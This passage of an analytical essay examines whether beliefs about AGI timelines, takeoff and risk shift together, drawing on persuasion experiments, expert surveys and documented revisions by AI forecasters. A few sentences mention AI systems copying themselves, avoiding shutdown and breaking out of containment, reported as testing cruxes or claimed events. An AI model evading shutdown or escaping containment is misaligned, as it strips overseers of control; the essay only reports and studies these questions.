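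The messages changed the attitudes they targeted and some others too. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more. The changes in other attitudes generally resulted from the change in the targeted one, as dynamic constraint requires. We wouldn't expect that pattern if the messages had simply affected several attitudes at once.

In the interview with Grossmann, Brandt says the secondary changes were "not big" and that persuasion has modest effects even on its target. Such small effects make the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Coppock and Green also averaged over topics that were mostly far apart, where a network would predict little or no movement, while Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt tested whether nearby beliefs moved more. But the strong correlations in the employment experiment should have made spillover likely there, so distance can't fully explain the difference.

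### Telling people that two issues are connected

People might fail to update related beliefs simply because those beliefs don't come to mind. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, turns this idea into a model. Let x and y be a person's positions on two related issues, from 0 to 1, where consistency would mean having the same position on both. The person checks the second belief against the first only if

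λ(x − y)² > c × k

where λ is how much inconsistency bothers them, k is the effort of searching their memory, and c is 1 normally but lower if something reminds them of the connection. Suppose λ is 1, the two positions are 0.5 apart, and k is 0.4. The inconsistency costs 0.25, which is less than the effort of 0.4, so the person leaves the second belief alone. If a reminder halves the effort to 0.2, checking becomes worthwhile, and the second belief moves to match the first.

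Keskintürk tested this on 2,414 Americans, randomly divided into five groups. Two groups saw information about either income inequality or social mobility (people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder). Two more saw the same information followed by a sentence saying that some experts think the two issues may be linked. The fifth was a control group. As expected, the information changed beliefs about its own topic but not the other. Adding the sentence that linked the issues didn't produce any detectable spillover either.

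The estimates with the extra sentence were in the predicted direction but very imprecise, so a small effect is possible. The reminder was much gentler than the one about contradictions, since it mentioned that the issues might be connected but not that anyone's answers conflicted. When Keskintürk showed participants what they had answered on both issues, most thought their answers were consistent. In the model, the left-hand side may have been close to zero for them, in which case even a very strong reminder would have changed nothing.

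Keskintürk knows at least a dozen other researchers who have looked for dynamic constraint, usually with mixed or negative results, and says almost all of them leave such results unpublished. Published studies may therefore make spillover look more common than it is.

### What each explanation predicts

Even if one model of AI progress caused all of a person's beliefs about AGI, changing one belief would not necessarily change the others. It would depend on why the first belief changed.

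Ana, from the earlier example, was 60 percent confident in her model. She gave each of its conclusions a 95 percent chance if the model was right and 20 percent if it was wrong, or 65 percent overall. Suppose two of those conclusions are that AGI will arrive by 2035 and that takeoff will be fast. If a report raises her confidence in the model to 80 percent, her confidence in each conclusion should also rise to 80 percent (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 20).

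Now suppose she instead reads about a vast government programme that could produce AGI by 2035 even if her model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the programme raises the chance of AGI by then from 20 to 60 percent. Her overall confidence in AGI by 2035 rises to 81 percent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60), about as large an increase as the first report caused. But she has learned nothing about the model, so her confidence in a fast takeoff should stay at 65 percent. An experimenter would find full spillover from the first report and none from the second, although the same model connects her beliefs in both cases.

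The opinion articles were mostly like the second report. Long waits at veterans' hospitals are a reason to change veterans' health care, but they are weak evidence about how much regulation banks need. *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a 2025 preprint, supports this distinction with two experiments in which language models asked people about a deeply held attitude and the belief that mattered most to it. Some people then read a factual argument against that belief, and others read one against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, but the first changed the attitude more and for longer.

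| Explanation | What should happen to the targeted belief | What should happen to related beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | It moves if the evidence is good | They move only if the evidence bears on the shared model |
| Motivated coherence | It resists, at least if it matters to the person's side | If it moves anyway, they shift to fit it |
| Shared source | It moves, unless people trust the source more than the evidence | They stay put until a trusted source or a critic connects them |

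These experiments count against the simplest version of motivated coherence. If people were defending whole packages of beliefs, the targeted beliefs should have been hard to change, but they changed in every experiment, and in the first one the change was still detectable a month later. People also don't seem to defend their most connected beliefs hardest. In *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, Brandt and Vallabha (2023) tried to persuade 890 conservatives and nearly 2,600 liberals, and attitudes that were more central to a person's other attitudes didn't seem harder to change.

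Still, railway funding matters little to most people's sense of who they are. People can also revise related judgments when one changes, as the students in Holyoak and Simon's libel case did. But those students had to reach a verdict, while the people reading opinion articles had nothing to decide. Someone deciding whether to support a pause in AI development is more like the students.

The results fit learned packages best. If people have learned which views go together but not why, their answers will be correlated, and a fact about one issue won't change their views on the others, though a reminder that they are being inconsistent may. New issues can join a package in the same way. Brandt told Grossmann about an experiment on a farm subsidy policy that participants knew little about. Hearing that one party supported the policy changed what people thought of it and led them to see it as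 connected to almost every other issue in the study. That agrees with the parallel-groups experiment, where early answers determined which views went with which party.

This support is only moderate. If people learn beliefs as a package, changing one should mostly leave the others unchanged, but an experiment too weak to detect any change would give the same result. The small spillovers that Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found also suggest that some of the links between people's beliefs are real.

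### Do the results apply to AGI specialists?

Specialists may update more consistently than the participants in these studies. Some calculate their forecasts from explicit models, so a new estimate of how fast algorithms improve changes both their predicted date for AGI and their predicted speed of takeoff. This is close to the logical constraint Converse described. But these models don't produce views on China or AI rights, and specialists may have learned those views the way a congressional aide learned a party's position on taxes.

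The political experiments also mostly asked what the government should do, and participants had little reason to work out the implications of a single article. Forecasters may spend months on a question, and events will eventually show how accurate they were. A specialist's beliefs about timelines and takeoff may therefore be more closely connected than a voter's beliefs about railways and banks.

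Few experiments have tried to change specialists' minds about AI. Field randomly gave the machine-learning researchers in the survey one of four readings: a passage on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The readings barely changed their views, and Field suggests that this resistance reflects coherent worldviews. But only 87 people reached this stage of the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only fairly large effects. And since no targeted belief clearly changed, the experiment can't show whether a change in one belief would have spread to others.

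People new to the subject of AI risk change their views more easily than experts do. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares argued that superhuman AI could cause human extinction and Kestin raised objections. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

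The study had no control group, everyone had chosen to attend the talk, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The experts may have been defending their views, or they may have heard the arguments before. In either case, a talk that changes newcomers' beliefs may not change experts' beliefs, and if it doesn't, researchers can't use it to trace how a change in one of the experts' beliefs affects the others.

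## Have AGI forecasters revised single beliefs or whole packages?

People who forecast AGI in public make dated statements, so anyone can check which of their other stated views changed when a forecast changed. Another kind of record comes from a project in which people who disagreed about AI risk spent eight weeks trying to find out why.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven of the participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover, by 2100. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts on AI or its risks. The other 11 were all experts who were worried about this risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy,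 which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, but often for reasons unrelated to the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

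The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed so much. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar AI testing organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is an average over both possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still narrow the gap much more. For example, a finding with a one in ten chance of halving the gap would also narrow it by 5 percent on average.

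Individuals were more open to changing their forecasts than the gap between the groups suggests. At least half the people in each group had a question whose answer would shift their forecast about as much as in the Institute's illustration. In that example, someone who puts the risk at 25 percent would drop to 6.2 percent if an event with a one in five chance happened, and rise to 29.7 percent if it didn't. But the questions mostly differed between the groups. The concerned group's were about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI. Progress in many AI abilities, which the groups argue about constantly, wasn't a strong crux for either.

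Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines what happens was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 30 and 40 percent respectively, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

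A belief that real-world processes stay slow would produce this pattern, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Starting points this general can support most of the beliefs in a package, and they are hard to refute with anything that might happen by 2030.

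Whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative crux for both groups. The researchers think this is probably because people would infer that their peers had learned something important, though they might also want to fit in. Either way, members of a camp who watch one another could keep their views for years and then all change them at once.

The project was more about risk than timelines. Of two people who both give AGI a 90 percent chance by 2100, one could expect it in 2030 and the other in 2090. The researchers also chose participants for their strong disagreements, and people with less extreme views might have revised their beliefs more.

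### What larger panels expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers many more people. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

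These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than they would be without that assumption. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 given that it does, then the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

The panel had answered one of the questions nine months earlier, rating how large AI's effects would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The already small gap between the two groups shrank by about half. About 15 percent of people raised their rating by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more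 than a point.

The panel's answers don't fit the usual packages either, because the group that expected faster progress was also more hopeful about AI. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2028, while the public expected this by 2037. Seventy percent of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. These group figures can't show whether, within each group, the people who expected faster progress were also more hopeful.

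Some of these forecasts soon looked outdated. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks at that level of reliability, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before the survey closed. The panel also answered months before AI's mathematical results that autumn, which changed several prominent forecasters' minds.

### The AI 2027 authors change their dates

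Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have revised their dates in both directions. The table gives their medians. The milestone changes twice, so only neighbouring rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
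| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) tracks only a stronger milestone, AI that beats top human experts. The authors' predicted dates for it moved later during 2025, then moved earlier, to between September 2027 and September 2028.

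In the joint essay in Asterisk, they attributed their move to later dates during 2025 to events since *AI 2027* came out and improvements to their timelines model. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that was a worse measure and led with the lower figure, which people trying to protect an early date probably would not have done.

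The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons its forecasters then moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. New data suggested that this length was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

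He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months. Because the change was a judgement rather than a measurement like the faster trend, it's harder for an outsider to tell whether good news elsewhere influenced it.

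In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved two beliefs in the package in opposite directions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they shortened their timelines slightly but judged a very fast takeoff less likely, because their model now included the time companies need to retrain AI before they can benefit from better algorithms. They also conceded that China hadn't consolidated its AI projects the way their scenario had imagined for mid-2026, though this missed prediction had no obvious effect on their dates. Someone defending a package would have less cause to revise each belief separately, for its own reasons.

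The same update shows how other people's opinions get into a calculation. Kokotajlo thought AI was already doubling the speed of coding, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. His simple model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months after a correction, which would give 15 months. Kokotajlo used five months, which gives 21, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Deferring to them may therefore have made his calculated date about half a year later.

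Lifland and colleagues admit they may have picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model beforehand. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of forecasting an Automated Coder gave similar forecasts, but he had guessed the inputs to all three.

### A result their model hadn't expected

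The largest change followed METR's report on Anthropic in early November 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI. They inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

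A forecaster who accepted that model shouldn't have changed their view very much. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80 percent of the time if it was real, and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. Someone who started at 4 percent should then be 25 percent confident that it was real (0.032 / 0.128). To reach 75 percent, they would have to think that METR would report a speed-up only about 1 percent of the time if it wasn't real. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

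So the authors must have trusted METR a great deal, doubted their own model, or found other evidence persuasive. All three are plausible. They had already been adjusting the model's output for possible mistakes, though in August both Lifland and Halstead thought unknown mistakes were a reason to expect *later* dates. They also had other extrapolations, including one that continues the recent rate of progress without further acceleration and still reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, so their early date no longer depends on a feedback loop that critics dispute.

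Their view of alignment hardly changed through any of this, and only the urgency of their advice depended on the date. In November 2025, when their dates were at their latest, they still thought that other ways of controlling AI would fail against superhuman systems. We should expect their view to stay this stable if the date is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

Some thought the report deserved less weight. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned it, was about to sell shares to the public, and had redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought people were updating in the right direction but that many should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already described what was happening. Mowshowitz also worried that some were now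 overreacting.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The more important objection is that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate that research, but think superintelligence will then have to wait for data from other fields. METR's report doesn't address that step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds about superintelligence.

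People were making this argument before the result came in, so it is less likely to be an excuse. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters because people already disagreed about whether automated AI research would transform the economy.

### Reactions to AI mathematics

In autumn 2026, AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) counts this among the main reasons for now expecting superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away.

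Patel argues that what these systems did in mathematics, trying one well-defined idea after another, is more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and there is little evidence that AI can supply new concepts. But an AI company mainly wants to know which training recipe works best.

Patel has also kept a belief that used to support a late date. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work, but no longer infers long timelines from this. A survey that asked only whether current models can learn on the job would have missed this change.

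The computer scientist Scott Aaronson revised more beliefs at once. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents were breaking out of containment and AI was solving major mathematical problems. He thinks both have now happened, and has no patience with people who keep replacing each test with a harder one. Each half of this apparent package had its own evidence, since the escapes bear on whether AI can be controlled and the mathematics on how capable it is. Aaronson is reconstructing the test from memory, which makes his account weaker evidence.

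Greenblatt's revision was narrower. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why he thought Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by then was unlikely to come true, and what progress would have to look like along the way if it were right. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* corrected one of his estimates. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about four times longer than METR's if the results were easy to check, but the true figure seemed to be around 20 times. He concluded that AI was further along and more useful than he had thought, so he expected faster progress that year. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, though, AI still did somewhat worse than on METR's tasks.

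Erdil's timeline has probably shortened too. He used to put substantial growth 30 or more years away, and he now gives 2040 for full automation. These are different milestones, but full automation should bring at least substantial growth. He still doubts a software-only singularity will happen, and told Patel that the evidence for one isn't strong enough. His short-term forecasts are nonetheless bold. By 2027 he expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game sold on Steam, a large online video game shop.

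Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their views least. Their thesis is about how slowly people adopt technology, so a laboratory result hardly affects it, even one that seems to support it. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that anyone nudged towards the "normal technology" view by this might have misunderstood the view.

| Forecaster | What moved | What stayed | Evidence cited | Did the change follow from the stated model? |
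|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | AGI dates, later and then sooner; takeoff a little slower in August 2026 | Aligning superhuman AI is essential and unsolved | Task lengths, their graded predictions, METR's report | Mostly, until a result that the model had thought very unlikely |
| Greenblatt | Speed of progress | AI does worse on ordinary company work | Long software tasks that are easy to check | Yes, and he stated the earlier error |
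| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, instead of most of a decade away or more | Current models lack basic learning abilities | Mathematics, METR's report, companies' own figures | Partly; a new argument replaced an old inference |
| Erdil | Probably the date, now 2040 | A software-only singularity is unlikely soon | Too little evidence of one | Yes, as far as the reasons are public |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little | Adoption limits AI's effects | Benchmarks are a poor guide to real work | Yes, but the model rules out few short-term results |

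### How much a few public forecasters can show

These cases show that forecasters sometimes change only part of a package. Each person who changed their view kept a belief that their camp's critics would have expected them to give up or adjust. But the sample can't show how common this is, because people who explain their revisions in public are unusually willing to revise.

These forecasters are also unusually precise about dates. Readers will notice if Kokotajlo's forecasts move by six months, but they might see no sign of it if he became ten percentage points less sure that alignment is very hard, because he states that belief mostly in words. Revisions of a single belief could therefore look more common than they are.

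The forecasters aren't independent of one another either, so their agreement, like that of Maya's ten forecasters, is weaker evidence than their number would suggest. Kokotajlo defers partly to Greenblatt, and he and Lifland commented on Greenblatt's post about Anthropic's prediction. Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay announcing the change of mind.

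Forecasts seem to move together. A chart of dated AGI forecasts by people with good records shows only one person moving to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In a list of predictions for 2026, Marcus said that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027, doubted that many people would publicly disagree, and marvelled at how much the mood had shifted in a few months. By the following November it had shifted back. Everyone was seeing the same new systems, which could explain why forecasts moved together even if no one deferred to anyone else. But participants in the 2023 project had said they would learn a lot from their peers' changes of mind, and in 2026 many of those peers changed their minds within a few weeks of one another.

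The 2022 survey of deference suggests that Paul Christiano is one of the people others are most likely to follow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. Christiano also wants a pause in work on better algorithms at the frontier. Listeners who adopt both views from him will add to the correlation between beliefs about timelines and policy, even if he reached them separately.

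### Common ground, a year later

The joint essay in Asterisk by authors from both camps is a useful baseline because it lists 11 points they agreed on in November 2025. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the group together and wrote the first draft, which the others edited until it represented their views.

Both sides agreed on several forecasts. They thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up the research as a whole only modestly, because some other part would become the bottleneck. They also expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science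 independently.

The last of these proved wrong for mathematics within a year, and both camps had made the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that proofs need no experiments, so mathematics is weak evidence about the rest of science. METR's estimate also gives some reason to doubt what the two camps agreed about bottlenecks. If AI has made research 1.7 times faster while people still do much of the work, partial automation has already sped up research more than either side expected.

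The agreement about 2029 was fragile from the start. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* coauthors accepted it "only barely", since his median was 2030, and they could sign it only because they had moved their forecasts later during 2025. A year later they thought that AI of roughly that strength might well arrive before 2028. The two camps had come close on this question because of a temporary shift in one camp's forecasts.

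Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI within a decade would count against their view. In a passage quoted in the joint essay, they wrote that they are also more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it keeps making better versions of itself. Narayanan has also reportedly said that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. By these standards, METR's finding should lower their confidence if it's right, but only a little, because people at Anthropic are still running the research.

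Both sides have described their remaining disagreement as one between whole outlooks. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the biggest difference "paradigmatic" and says the strongest answer to their separate claims is everything the Project has written. It argues that if AI starts improving itself within two to ten years, calculations about what AI can't do will stop mattering. This is a common-cause account of the package, because a single premise overrides many separate objections.

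The policies in the joint essay depend much less on that premise. Both camps wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for companies secretly letting AI improve itself. The *AI 2027* team could move its forecast years earlier without withdrawing any of these proposals. The essay did not propose the pause that the team now considers urgent.

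## Which tests could tell the explanations apart?

A forecaster might change two beliefs in the same month because both depend on the same model, because of loyalty to a camp, or because a respected colleague changed their mind. The public record usually fits all three explanations, so researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results. Some tests need only a well-designed survey, and others need an experiment.

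### Four beliefs, one cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman argued that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others because of a single factor, general intelligence. Nobody can observe such a factor directly, but if it is the only reason people's scores are correlated, the correlations must fit a particular pattern. The same is true of beliefs that are correlated only because of a single factor.

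Suppose four beliefs are correlated only because one model of AI progress supports them all. A belief's "loading" is its correlation with acceptance of the model. Say the loadings are 0.8 for the belief that current methods suffice, 0.7 for short timelines, 0.6 for a fast takeoff and 0.5 for the belief that control is hard. The correlation between any two beliefs is the product of their loadings, so methods and timelines have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The four beliefs can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same result each time.

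| Pairs | One cause | One cause and an extra link |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and timelines; takeoff and control | 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168 | 0.56 × 0.45 = 0.252 |
| Methods and takeoff; timelines and control | 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Methods and control; timelines and takeoff | 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168 | 0.168 |

The products are equal because each one contains all four loadings. Statisticians call the differences between the products tetrads, which "vanish" when the products match. In the last column, something besides the model, perhaps a general unease about rapid change, also connects takeoff and control. This raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.45, so one product no longer matches the others.

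Beliefs can pass this test without having a single cause. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three products also match if three of the beliefs have one cause and the fourth has another. A survey about methods, timelines, takeoff and AI rights could therefore pass even if views on AI rights had a different cause from the rest. A better survey would ask about two beliefs that a model of AI progress supports, such as timelines and takeoff, and two that it hardly affects, such as China policy and AI rights. If each pair has its own cause, only two of the three products will match.

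The test has technical limits too. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) credits Heywood with showing in 1931 that matching products, which Spearman and others took as proof of a single factor, aren't enough when some correlations are negative. The classical version also assumes a linear model, in which each belief strengthens in proportion to acceptance of the underlying view. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) calls this assumption too restrictive for some uses.

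Small samples are a more ordinary problem. In samples of 111 people, the size of Field's survey, a true correlation of 0.30 would measure between 0.12 and 0.46 95% of the time, so it would be hard to distinguish from 0.45. With 1,000 people, the range would be 0.24 to 0.36.

Even with a large sample, matching products don't identify the cause. As with screening off, the cause could equally be loyalty to a camp or reading one author.

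The correlations may not need a common cause. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) showed that mental abilities would be positively correlated if they helped one another develop. For example, a child with a good memory might learn more words, which might make new facts easier to remember.

Beliefs could reinforce one another in a similar way. Suppose four beliefs start out unrelated, and each then settles at its starting strength plus a tenth of the combined final strength of the other three. Every pair then has the same correlation, about 0.27, so the three products are equal, at about 0.07, and the beliefs pass the test. The coherence shifts in the libel experiment came from mutual influence of this kind. In practice, some pairs of beliefs would probably reinforce each other more than others, which would usually make the products unequal.

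Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. If the products clearly differ, a single cause, whether a model, an identity or an author, probably doesn't explain the package by itself. If they match, researchers still have to find out which cause it is by looking at what people believe and how they respond to evidence.

### Asking for the same forecast twice

Someone who works out forecasts from a model should give compatible answers to two versions of the same question, but AI researchers as a group give incompatible ones.

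In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

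The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first of these surveys and noted that the forecasts for full automation of labour were much later. The newest edition is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, based on a 2024 survey.

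Another change of wording made a large difference. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and asked how likely each milestone was by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For the "all tasks" question, the 50 percent point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second.

Nobody knows why the gap between tasks and occupations is so large. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then tried to name one of the last jobs machines would be able to do. In the paper's 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite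 the instructions.

These results suggest that many AI researchers don't have a worked-out model that produces a date, which isn't surprising because most of them don't specialise in the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the surveys reports that only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

But the gap isn't evidence of motivated reasoning, since neither wording obviously favours a side. Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned the questions to different people, so the two groups are comparable, but we can't tell which individuals would have contradicted themselves.

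Researchers could adapt this test to AGI camps by asking the same person both questions a few weeks apart. People who use a model should give similar dates or be able to explain the difference. People who took a date from an author may repeat it when they recognise the question's wording and improvise when they don't.

To look for motives, researchers could ask a random half of participants whether they support a pause just before asking them for an AGI date, and ask the other half afterwards. If supporters gave earlier dates when the pause question came first, and opponents gave later ones, their views on the policy would be influencing their forecasts, since the order of the questions gives no evidence about AI.

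Researchers could also use the existing surveys, whose anonymised answers are public. All respondents were asked how likely extremely bad outcomes from AI are, so researchers could test whether early dates go with high estimates of risk under both wordings. If this held only for "all tasks", the association would depend on how people understood that phrase, and a general model of AI progress would explain it poorly.

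### Whose side do the mistakes favour?

People who know little about a subject make mistakes in both directions, but biased people make more of the mistakes that suit them. Stefan Schubert, then a researcher at the London School of Economics, and Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, used this idea in a political bias test for Americans. People first give their political views and then answer factual questions. The true answers to some of the questions suit their side, and the true answers to others don't. They get one score for knowledge and another for bias. An environmentalist who is nearly always right when the truth suits environmentalists, and often wrong when it doesn't, would get a high bias score.

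Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, similarly distinguished unsystematic mistakes from mistakes due to partisan bias when they asked Americans to sort statements into facts and opinions. These mistakes were more common than accurate answers. People with more polarised feelings about the parties were more likely to treat their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions.

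An AI version could use forecasts whose outcomes are known. Suppose ten outcomes helped the case for short timelines and ten helped the case for long ones. Ines, who expects AGI soon, predicted nine of the first ten correctly but only five of the second. Noor predicted seven of each. Both got 14 out of 20, but five of Ines's six mistakes favour her side. This could be luck, because an unbiased person who is right 70 percent of the time would score at least four higher on one set than the other about once in 12 tries. Twenty questions are too few to tell whether one person is biased, though they might be enough to show a difference between two large groups.

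The best questions are ones on which people disagreed. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent. AI has since solved one. Both camps should also agree in advance which side each outcome would help, since it's easy to reinterpret a result afterwards.

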